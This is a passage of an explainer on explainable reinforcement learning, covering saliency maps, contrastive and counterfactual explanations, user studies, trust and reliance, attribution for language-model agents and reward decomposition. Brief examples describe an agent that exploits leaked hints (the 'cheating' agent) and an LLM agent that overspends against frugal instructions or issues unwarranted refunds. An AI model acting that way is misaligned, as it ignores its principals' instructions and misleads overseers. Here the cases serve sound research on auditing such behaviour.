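# Local, global and contrastive explanations of AI agents: what each tells a human decision-maker

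## Agents, decisions and the kinds of explanation

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and picks an action in pursuit of a goal. Programs that play video games and software that drives cars are both agents. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, apply the word to a program that draws up shift schedules for nurses. An explanation of an agent is an account that helps a person understand why the agent acted as it did or how it will act.

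Most research on such explanations concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward. Researchers call the field explainable reinforcement learning, or XRL. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace the recent interest in XRL to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The project began with programs that label data and later included agents.

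### States, policies and action values

The state is the situation the agent is in when it chooses an action. For a driving agent, it might consist of the car's lane and speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. For an agent that plays an Atari game, it is usually the image on the screen. The policy is the rule that gives an action for each state. A programmer can write a policy by hand, but more often it is a neural network produced by training. Training adjusts the network's many numbers, and nobody can read them as a list of reasons. Each action leads to a new state and brings a reward, a number the designers use to express what they want.

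The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, so it may give up a reward now for a larger one later. This sum is called the return. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) writes it with a discount factor, γ (gamma), that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, and the same reward nine steps later counts for about 0.39.

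The action value, or Q-value, attaches such a sum to a choice. It is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s now and then follows its policy:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over chance outcomes. Many agents take the action with the highest value. "Expects" is shorthand for a calculation, since the values are estimates learned in training. Gajcin and Dusparic warn that these estimates can be inexact and are difficult to compare between agents. An explanation based on action values can therefore report the agent's estimate accurately and still be wrong about what will happen on the road.

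The example from here on is a driving agent in the middle lane of a highway. It can choose among three actions, and its designers reward it for changing lanes, driving fast and being in the right-hand lane. All the numbers in the example are invented.

| Action | Lane change | Speed | Right lane | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Slow down | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

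The agent moves right. Each figure is a total over the future, so it includes rewards the agent expects later. Accelerating earns 3 for the right lane, even though the car stays in the middle for now, because the agent expects to get there later. A passenger doesn't see these figures, only a car that moved right when it could have gone faster.

### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

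A classifier takes one input and returns one label. When a bank's credit model rejects an application, for example, an explanation can draw on that application alone. Viewed narrowly, an agent works the same way, because its network takes a state and returns an action. This similarity let researchers apply several classifier explanation methods to agents with little change. Gajcin and Dusparic accept the similarity but also describe where it fails.

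An agent's current state depends on its earlier actions, so part of the reason for an action can lie in the past. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a small grid in which an agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. The agent turns right at one point because it picked up the blue key some moves before. The reason for an action can also be a goal many steps away or a trade-off between objectives. In the same grid, the agent crosses ice, at a small risk of a large penalty, because that route is faster. A list of the squares that influenced the move would include the ice but not the preference for speed over safety. Some methods for explaining classifiers are also hard to apply to agents because they use the classifier's training examples, and an agent that learns by trial and error has no natural equivalent.

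Agents also commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions on the way to a goal (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Someone who reviewed an explanation for every action would have hundreds to read and might still miss the larger plan. One trip also covers only a small fraction of the states the agent could meet, since traffic can be arranged in more ways than anyone could check. An explanation of the agent's overall behaviour has to leave out nearly everything, so how useful it is depends on how a person or a formula selected what to keep.

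### Scope, form, content and origin

The terms "local", "global" and "contrastive" answer different questions about an explanation, and it is easier to consider those questions separately. Writers often list the three side by side, as if every explanation had to be one of them.

An explanation's scope is how much of the agent's behaviour it covers. A local explanation accounts for one decision in one state, such as why the car moved right just now. A global explanation describes how the agent behaves across many states, such as drifting to the right whenever the lane is free. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) adopted this distinction from research on classifiers, along with the idea that global explanations lead people to trust a model and local ones lead them to trust a single prediction.

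Explanations differ in form depending on whether they compare the decision with an alternative. A complete explanation sets out what led to the decision, without a comparison. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?". What the agent did is the fact and the alternative is the foil, terms that Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The answer depends on the foil. The car moved right rather than accelerate because it expected 5 more from the right lane and only 4 less from speed, a net advantage of 1. It moved right rather than slow down because it expected 7 more from the right lane and 1 more from speed, a net advantage of 8. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, notes that people who ask only "why?" usually have a foil in mind, and that the foil reveals what they had expected.

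Contrastive questions can be about whole policies as well as single decisions. An example is "Why does this car keep right when the other one stays in the fast lane?" Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method that compares a driving policy trained for safety with one trained for speed. It finds states where the two disagree and reports which kinds of state each policy prefers.

Content is the material of the explanation, and it comes in four main sorts:

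- inputs, meaning the parts of the state that influenced the action, often as a saliency map, a heat map laid over an image;
- expected rewards, as in the rows of the highway table;
- demonstrated behaviour, such as a behaviour summary, a short selection of situations that shows how the agent acts;
- changed situations, in which the agent would have acted differently.

Finally, explanations differ in origin, with some built into the agent and others produced afterwards by a separate procedure. A policy in the form of a small decision tree needs no separate explanation, since anyone can follow the branches. A neural network does need one, which raises the question of faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what actually produced the decision. According to Puiutta and Veith, agents that are readable by design come with accurate explanations but tend to perform worse, while explanations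 made afterwards don't affect performance but are harder to make both satisfying and simple. Milani and colleagues are more critical of one practice, in which researchers collect reasons that people wrote for an agent's actions and train a second system to produce similar ones. The results can be plausible without being valid, and any trust they create is not based on how the agent decides.

Most combinations of the four answers are possible. For example, a chart that compares the rewards for moving right with those for accelerating is local, contrastive and made of expected rewards. Its origin is mixed, because the designers have to split the reward into kinds before training, but the chart is drawn only once the agent is running.

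### How surveys divide the field, and where they disagree

The two oldest divisions, local against global and built-in against after-the-fact, are still in use. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents that pursue several objectives at once, uses them to introduce the whole field. Other authors find that these divisions convey too little about agents. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) adds a time horizon, separating reactive explanations, which concern the present moment, from proactive ones, which concern anticipated consequences. Milani and colleagues classify explanations by the part of the agent they explain. "Feature importance" covers the immediate context of single actions, "learning process and MDP" covers past experience and the components of the task, including rewards (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of the task), and "policy level" covers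 long-term behaviour.

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed a dozen earlier surveys, found no consensus among them and proposed another scheme, which classifies methods by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of actions or one action) and how. The disagreement is clearest when surveys put the same method in different categories.

| Method | Gajcin and Dusparic | Milani and colleagues | Saulières |
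|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Local | Feature importance | Action |
| Reward decomposition (splitting an action value by kind of reward) | Contrastive, local or global | Learning process and MDP | Action |
| Decision tree that imitates a neural network | Global | Feature importance | Policy |
| Behaviour summary | Global | Policy level | Policy |

The real disagreement is over how to classify decision trees. Milani and colleagues put them with the explanations of single actions. Saulières accepts that a tree can be used that way but classifies it under policies, because its main product is a readable policy, from which the explanation of any one action follows. Both classifications fit, because the scope of the explanation depends on how the reader uses the tree. A developer who reads the whole tree has a global explanation, while a driver who follows one branch after a strange manoeuvre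 has a local one.

Saulières's survey, whose selection stops at 2024, includes 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences of actions. Saulières attributes this gap to the influence of research on classifiers, where there are no sequences to explain. For anyone who has to use these methods, it matters more that 55 of 238 papers squarely within the field tested their method in a study with people, and that for the rest it is an assumption that the explanations help anybody.

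### A contrast is not a counterfactual

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are often confused, probably because both can be sensible answers to the same question. A contrastive explanation compares what the agent did with something else it might have done in the same situation. A counterfactual explanation describes what the agent would have done in a changed situation, called a counterfactual state. Suppose the passenger asks why the car did not accelerate. A contrastive answer is that the agent expects to gain more from the right lane than it loses in speed. A counterfactual answer is that the car would have accelerated if a lorry had been blocking the right lane (this detail is also invented).

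*Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) and *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) both note that authors often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. *Alterfactual Explanations* distinguishes them by saying that a counterfactual explanation presents the changes to the input that would have led to the foil. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, pairs contrast with the question "Why x and not y?" and counterfactuals with "What if?". Miller's 2017 paper identifies an older source of confusion, which is that some authors call the foil itself "the counterfactual case". Miller therefore uses "counterfactual" for a hypothetical change to a cause and "foil" for a hypothetical outcome. Usage is still inconsistent. For example, *TREX* describes counterfactual methods as addressing why the agent chose one action over another, which in the terms used here is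 a contrast.

Merhout and Inclezan's nurse scheduler shows a borderline case. When a user asks about one of its decisions, the program supposes that the decision had gone the other way and looks for the harm that would have followed. It can measure harm because every broken rule carries a penalty. One nurse on a night shift that needs three costs 7 points, a base of 5 plus the 2 missing nurses, and splitting a nurse's weekly days off costs 3. The explanation then has the form "the agent did this because otherwise that shift would have been understaffed". Merhout and Inclezan call the imagined schedule counterfactual, reasonably enough, since it never happened. But what they change is the agent's action, and the staffing needs and the nurses' wishes stay put, so the result belongs with contrasts. (Their "policies" are the rules the scheduler should respect, a different sense of the word from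 the one used here.)

The two kinds of answer are useful to the passenger in different ways. The contrast shows how the agent weighs speed against being in the right lane, which helps the passenger judge whether its priorities are acceptable. The answer about the lorry gives the passenger something to watch for on the road.

### What people need to do, and how studies test it

A driver who must be ready to take over from an agent needs to predict its next action. A fleet manager may have to choose between two agents. A developer wants to find a fault, either before release or after an accident. Someone who receives the agent's output as advice has to accept or override it. Gyevnar and Towers group such purposes under two headings: debugging, which happens before deployment or in later investigations, and teaming, where people oversee the agent, receive its support or work next to it while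 it runs. They add that an explanation designed for debugging can be useless for teaming. A researcher may learn a lot from a display that doesn't help an end user decide when to trust the agent.

All of these jobs draw on a mental model, the person's own picture of how the agent works and what it will do. Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so the easy method is to ask people whether they understood the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers object that such ratings record opinions and don't test practical effect. The alternative is to give people a task they can do well only if their mental model is right.

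Action prediction is the usual test. Participants see a state, perhaps with an explanation, and say what the agent will do next. Researchers can easily check the answers against the policy, but in some settings the action is easy to guess, and predicting one step correctly shows little about whether a participant understands a plan that runs for hundreds. The test also rules out any explanation that names the next action, since it would give away the answer. Other studies ask participants to describe the agent's strategy in their own words, which covers more than the next step but requires researchers to score free text. In agent comparison, participants see explanations of two or more agents and pick the better agent for some purpose. This task is closest to the fleet manager's job, though people can pick the right agent for a bad reason.

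In goal identification, participants try to work out what an agent is trying to achieve. Researchers train several agents in one environment, each with a different reward, so every question has a known correct answer. Towers, Du and colleagues used the video game Ms. Pacman in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred participants recruited online saw explanations of four types and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

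| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Participants clearly did better than chance only with the video. With the reward chart, they beat chance because of one goal, losing a life. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could recognise it from the sign alone. On the other three goals, they did little better than chance. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people thought mattered for a given goal differed from those that mattered to the network.

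The task does favour explanations that look ahead, and neither a saliency map nor a sentence about the next move is meant to reveal a goal. The study also used only one game, and participants spent a median of 14 minutes on the whole survey. The finding about self-assessment is harder to dismiss. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation, and of how easy it made the task, did not correlate with their accuracy. With the sentence about the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. Asking participants only whether the explanations were clear would therefore not have shown whether they worked.

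### Trust and reliance

Trust and reliance also need to be distinguished when a person has to accept or override an agent's advice. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, use the engineering psychologists Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's output. Questionnaires are the natural way to measure trust, but measuring reliance requires observing what people do.

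Studies have often used the word "trust" both for what people do and for what they say about a system. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments from 2019. Lai and Tan reported that explanations raised people's trust in a system that detects fake hotel reviews, measuring trust as the share of cases in which people followed the system. Cheng and colleagues reported that explanations of a university admissions algorithm did not change trust, which they measured with a survey scale. The results look contradictory, but the first concerns people's behavior and the second concerns their survey answers.

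Trust and reliance can differ in either direction. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. People may also rely on a system they distrust because they have no choice, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists more ordinary motives for reliance, including saving time and reducing workload.

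Over-reliance means accepting the agent's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. When the highway agent only advises and a person drives, the driver over-relies by following a recommendation to move right that the agent made because it failed to detect a stalled car there. The driver under-relies by rejecting that recommendation and staying in the middle lane when the right lane is free and better. Raees and Papangelis reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, and they caution that counting how often people agree with the agent cannot detect this. If the agent is right nine times out of ten, a driver who always follows it will also be right nine times out of ten, without catching any of its errors.

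## Feature attributions: which inputs a decision depended on

A feature attribution scores each part of an agent's input by how much it influenced a decision. For an agent that works from images, the parts are usually pixels and the scores form a saliency map. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) describe these maps as the most common way to explain such agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. The scores are computed by using gradients, perturbing the image, or passing relevance back through the network.

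### Three ways to score an input

A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when one input changes slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the simplest case, a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is the pair of weights. If w₁ is 5 and w₂ is 0.1, a small change in x₁ moves the output fifty times as far as the same change in x₂. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, but a single backward pass computes it for every pixel.

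The speed has a price. A gradient describes tiny changes to pixels, and these need not correspond to anything that could happen in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of game-playing agents hard to interpret for this reason. They chose to remove information from one small region at a time:

1. Blur the current frame around one point. If the ball is there, the network becomes less certain where the ball is.
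2. Run the agent on the blurred frame and record its logits, the raw scores for each action before the network turns them into probabilities.
3. Compare these with the logits for the original frame.
4. Repeat at every fifth pixel across and down, then enlarge the grid of results to the size of the frame.

The score for the point (i, j) is half the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

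S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ the blurred one and π the logits. Greydanus and colleagues blurred the region because covering it with a grey square would add edges and a colour that the network might react to. They made a second map in the same way from the agent's estimate of how well the game was going.

Layer-wise relevance propagation leaves the image alone. It starts from an output, say the action value of 10 for moving right, and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. In its basic form, neuron i receives from neuron j

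R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j's input. If neuron j has a relevance of 6 and drew two thirds of its input from one pixel and one third from another, the pixels receive 4 and 2. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) states the conservation rule behind this: each neuron hands down exactly as much relevance as it received. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to the output.

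Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how to divide it among a neuron's inputs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists several rules for dividing it. One rule, for the bottom layers of Atari agents, splits relevance equally among a neuron's inputs regardless of their weights. Two researchers could apply different rules to the same network and get different maps, even if both rules respect conservation.

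### Catching an agent that cheats

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their maps could expose an agent that played well for the wrong reason. They trained agents to copy an expert player and added a row of dots to the top of the screen. For some agents the dots indicated the expert's most likely move, while for a control group they were random. The two groups looked the same when playing, but their maps differed clearly because only the agents with useful dots relied on the dots.

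The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. The share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1%, and the share who chose the cheating agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8%. The same students answered both times, so some may have changed their minds only because they had watched twice. The flaw was also easy to see on a map, because the dots had a fixed place on the screen and no role in the game.

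### SARFA: keeping what matters to the chosen action

The Greydanus score adds up changes across all actions, including ones the agent did not take, so it can highlight inputs that are irrelevant to the chosen action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Explain Your Move*, using a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has nothing to do with the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so the map highlights it.

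Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first turns the action values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

It then hides one feature, which gives a changed state s′, and measures how far the share of the chosen action â falls:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

A feature that affects all actions equally leaves the shares as they were, so Δp is 0. SARFA also sets the chosen action aside and compares the shares of the remaining actions before and after. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 for identical distributions, and converts it to K = 1/(1 + D). The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

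S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

For example, the highway agent's action values were 10 for moving right, 9 for accelerating and 2 for slowing down, which gives moving right a share of 0.73. The new values below are also invented.

| Hidden part of the scene | New values (right, accelerate, slow down) | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam in the distance | 13, 12, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap in the right lane | 8, 9, 2 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 |
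| Lorry close behind | 10, 9, 9 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

SARFA leaves out the traffic jam, which makes every action worse by the same amount, and highlights the gap. Its low score for the lorry is more debatable, because the lorry is the reason the agent did not slow down. A passenger who asks "why didn't it brake?" gets a map that nearly leaves out the answer. The same problem arises in Puri and colleagues' chess position. They want a black pawn left off the map because removing it would only improve a different move, but that makes the pawn a reason for not playing that move.

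To test whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong club players (rated 1600 to 2000). Each puzzle came either without a map or with one made by SARFA, the Greydanus method, or an earlier method by Iyer and colleagues. The Iyer method scores a piece by how much the value of the chosen move falls when the piece is removed.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
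|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players did better with SARFA than with no map, but clearly worse with either of the other two maps than with none. The paper's text describes the Iyer maps as slightly better than none, but its figures contradict this. A map that highlights the wrong things can apparently make people do worse than they would unaided.

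However, the study tested whether the maps helped players with chess, not whether they helped players understand the agent. Stockfish is far stronger than these players, so a map of the pieces behind its move is a good hint about the solution. If Stockfish had been wrong, an equally accurate map would have pointed the players towards its bad move, but someone who supervises an agent needs to notice such mistakes.

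### VisionMask: learning to draw the map

Perturbation methods hide one region at a time, so they can miss features that matter only in combination. *Why the Agent Made That Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with VisionMask, a second neural network trained to produce the maps for a particular agent. Given a frame, it produces one mask per available action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Training keeps the pixels a mask selects, replaces the others with background, and feeds the result to the agent, which does not change.

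Training pushes the masks towards several goals. With the mask for the chosen action, the agent should still choose that action. With the mask for any other action, it should move away from its original choice, which is what makes the method contrastive. When the agent sees only the pixels that the chosen action's mask left out, it should have no preference among actions, since those pixels are supposed to be irrelevant. A penalty on mask size keeps the masks from selecting the whole image.

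*Why the Agent Made that Decision* compares VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. One measure is how often the agent picks the same action when it sees only the selected pixels. In Super Mario Bros it did so 95.9% of the time with VisionMask and 16.9% with either SARFA or the Greydanus method, but in a highway simulator the figures were 98.1% for VisionMask and 97.6% for SARFA. The measure favours VisionMask because it is trained to optimize nearly the same thing, whereas the perturbation methods only rank regions by importance.

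The human evaluation is weaker. Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine decisions with VisionMask's maps and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent. Over 89% found them helpful. This measures only opinion, and the evaluation did not compare the maps with other maps or with none. In the study by Towers and colleagues, such ratings did not predict accuracy. Zuo and colleagues also say that the maps help users calibrate their trust, but a question about helpfulness cannot establish that.

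### One map, two intentions

Suppose the highway agent moves right and the map highlights the car ahead. The agent could equally have moved to avoid the car or to overtake it, so a passenger might conclude that it was avoiding the car and could be wrong.

Two agents could change lanes because of the same car, one to get away from it because it has a large penalty for collisions, and the other to pass it because it has a large reward for speed. If a researcher blurs the car, both agents lose their reason to move, so both maps highlight it. A positive or negative sign on the score wouldn't distinguish the agents, since the car counts in favour of moving right for both. SARFA, which contrasts the actions, wouldn't distinguish them either, because it can show that the car matters to moving right in particular, but that is also true of both.

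The difference matters to the passenger because the cautious agent will probably hold its speed in the right lane, while the other will accelerate. To tell them apart, the passenger needs to know which rewards the agent expects or see how it drives in other traffic. This is consistent with Towers and colleagues' goal-identification study, in which SARFA saliency maps did poorly.

A map is good for the narrower task of spotting inputs the agent may be ignoring. If it does not highlight the car ahead at all, a developer has reason to check whether the agent has detected the car. Greydanus and colleagues used their maps this way on a weak Ms. Pacman agent. The maps did not highlight the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

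### Does the map depend on the network?

All of this assumes that the map is faithful. Adebayo and colleagues tested this for image classifiers by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and drawing a new map after each step. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that depended on that learning should change completely.

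Plain gradients passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values while working back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomization even though the numerical scores had changed. People are therefore poor at judging faithfulness by eye, because a map that traces the objects in a scene looks sensible whether or not the network used them.

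Huber and colleagues applied the test to agents, using five perturbation methods and 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. Most methods passed, but the Greydanus maps changed little when they randomized the output layer, even though that layer most directly affects the choice of action. When they rewrote the score to cover only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' complaint that the original score mixes all the actions together.

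Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network somehow, so Huber and colleagues added another test. They covered the whole frame, uncovered the pixels in order of their supposed importance, and measured how quickly the agent's support for its original action returned. No method did best in every case. SARFA was best at finding what mattered to the choice of action when the cover was black pixels. When the cover was random noise, maps of random numbers scored better than every method in two of the games, until the researchers changed how SARFA and one other method hid parts of the image.

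Both kinds of test have critics. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of randomizing the weights depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passes when the paper uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that tests which hide or reveal pixels are sensitive to the size of the patches and to what replaces them, so a good score on one such test is only modest evidence that a map is faithful. A map that stays much the same when the network's weights are randomized is a clearer warning, unless the choice of images turns out to explain the result.

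### Do people read the map correctly?

Even when a saliency map is faithful, a person still has to infer from its bright patches why the agent acted as it did. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experimental support.

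Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations using versions of Atari games in which a researcher can edit the game state directly. The agent therefore sees a normal screen instead of a blurred one.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can score heavily by opening a tunnel to the space behind. Attribution maps often highlight the tunnel, but a test did not support the popular interpretation that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. The highlight grew fainter when the tunnel moved left and stronger when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

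In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the score display, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance dropped by different amounts, but the display stayed about as bright on the maps. A developer could have learned from the maps that the display mattered, but not which changes to it would ruin the agent's play.

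The remaining explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies that come close. People proposed it after watching the maps, where they thought nearby enemies looked brighter. They had largely imagined this pattern. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance did not correlate substantially with its brightness, and moving the enemies closer made almost no difference.

These experiments covered one type of agent in two games, and they do not prove the maps false. An agent that had learned to exploit a gap on only one side of the wall would produce the same Breakout results even if the saliency method were perfectly faithful. The inference from "this region matters" to "the agent has learned this concept" failed. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining, meaning that a map can suggest a hypothesis but an experiment has to test it.

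Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) follow this advice in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They total the relevance on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average it over many frames instead of inspecting single maps. They then compare agents and check the differences against behaviour. In Breakout, agents from two training algorithms ended with about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents from two others. When the bricks changed colour, the first pair's scores collapsed, while the others' barely changed. Equivalent changes to low-relevance parts of the screen had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

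They also trained agents on a version of Pong with a second ball that gave no reward. The totals showed that the agents still depended on this ball to some degree, and the agents sometimes went after it in 100 controlled trials per agent. Three other saliency methods reproduced the main patterns. This is better evidence than a striking saliency map, but it requires labelled objects, many trained agents and control over the game. A developer may have all of these, but they aren't available to a passenger who wants to know about the car's last lane change.

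A program can do some of the checking too. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a system in which a language model investigates a game-playing agent and writes the explanation. The system may consult feature attributions but treats them as possibly wrong. It must confirm a statement before accepting it, using tools that run the agent on an edited state and observe what the agent does.

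### Attribution for agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model works from a long text record of instructions, user messages, stored memories and the output of tools such as search engines. Feature attribution aims to identify which part of that record led to an action. The methods closely resemble those for images, with tools or sentences in place of pixels.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) scores whole tools. It runs the agent with different subsets of its tools and estimates each tool's Shapley value, a game theory measure of the average difference one member makes to a group. Ten tools have 1,024 possible subsets, so AgentSHAP tries a random sample. It needs no access to the model's internals.

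Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, go down to single sentences. They replay the record to the model one step at a time and note how likely the model finds the action it eventually took. The gain at step i is

gᵢ = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

A large gain marks an influential step. The method then scores each sentence in that step by how much the action's probability falls when the sentence is removed and how well the sentence alone supports the action. A weakness of the formula is that when the same information appears twice, the earlier appearance tends to get the credit.

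In one of their examples, an agent that gives a family financial advice recommends a $1,000 ergonomic chair despite instructions to be extremely frugal. The method traces this to an earlier message in which the user described how an expensive laptop had helped to earn $800. In another, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund because its memory contains high ratings for past refunds. A search for errors would find nothing in either case, because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

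Qian and colleagues built eight such cases and asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have caused the action. About 94% of the time, the method's top sentence was one that all five had marked, compared with 81% for removing one sentence at a time. Eight cases is a small sample, and agreement with readers shows that an attribution is plausible, not that it is faithful. The drop in probability is firmer evidence because it comes from changing what the model reads.

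A single action can also have several sources. When a customer-service agent cancels a flight, the decision to cancel may rest on company policy, while the reservation number comes from the customer's message. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the attribution depend on the auditor's question. The method contrasts the action with an alternative that lacks the part being asked about, such as going ahead without that reservation number. It then uses gradients to find the text that favours the real action over the alternative, and gives more weight to text related to the question.

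Companies often don't reveal the internals of their models, so Liu and colleagues compute the gradients in small, openly available models that read the same record. Three of these models propose sources, and a language model chooses among them when they disagree. The benchmark contains 1,396 questions about agents' actions. On the part reserved for the final test, the system found the correct source 64.5% of the time, so an auditor would still get the wrong source for about one question in three. The best rival, a leading commercial model that read the record directly, was correct 60.4% of the time.

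Liu and colleagues say they trace the visible record, not the acting model's internal computation, so an answer the benchmark counts as correct may not identify why the agent acted. If the agent had cancelled the flight for an unrelated reason, the method could still point to the policy, and the benchmark would count that as correct.

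## Reward decomposition and causal accounts: what the agent expected to gain

The rewards an agent expects can help indicate whether it moved right to avoid the car ahead or to overtake it, which a saliency map does not show. But an ordinary agent learns only the total expected reward. If it values moving right at 10 and accelerating at 9, those numbers do not explain where the difference comes from. Reward decomposition splits the total by kind of reward, while causal accounts trace an action's consequences to something that brings a reward.

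### One estimate for each kind of reward

Designers usually build a reward out of several parts, like the highway agent's three, and normally a program adds these up and passes only the sum to the agent. To decompose the reward, the designers pass on the parts separately. The agent's neural network then has one output section, called a head, for each kind of reward c. Each head learns an action value Q_c(s, a) for its own kind, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum:

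Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, built such a network to speed up learning, not to explain anything. Each part of a reward tends to depend on only a few features of the state, which makes its value easier to learn. In one test, an agent had to collect five pieces of fruit scattered over ten possible places in a grid. A network with one head per place did clearly better than the same network trained on the total.

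In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed showing the parts to people as a bar chart. To compare two actions, they subtract one set of values from the other:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Comparing moving right with accelerating gives bars of 0 for lane changes, −4 for speed and +5 for the right lane. They add up to 1, the difference between the two action values, so a passenger can also see that the decision was close.

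### Parts that don't fit together

The agent really does choose by adding up these values, so the bars are faithful to the choice. They may still be wrong about what will happen next. In van Seijen and colleagues' main version, each head learns by moving its estimate towards

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Each head takes its own maximum. The speed value is therefore what the car would earn if it drove only for speed from the next step on, and the right-lane value is what it would earn if it cared only about keeping right. No car can do both, so the sum tends to be too high. van Seijen and colleagues knew that it generally differs from the true best value and accepted this because the agents learned faster.

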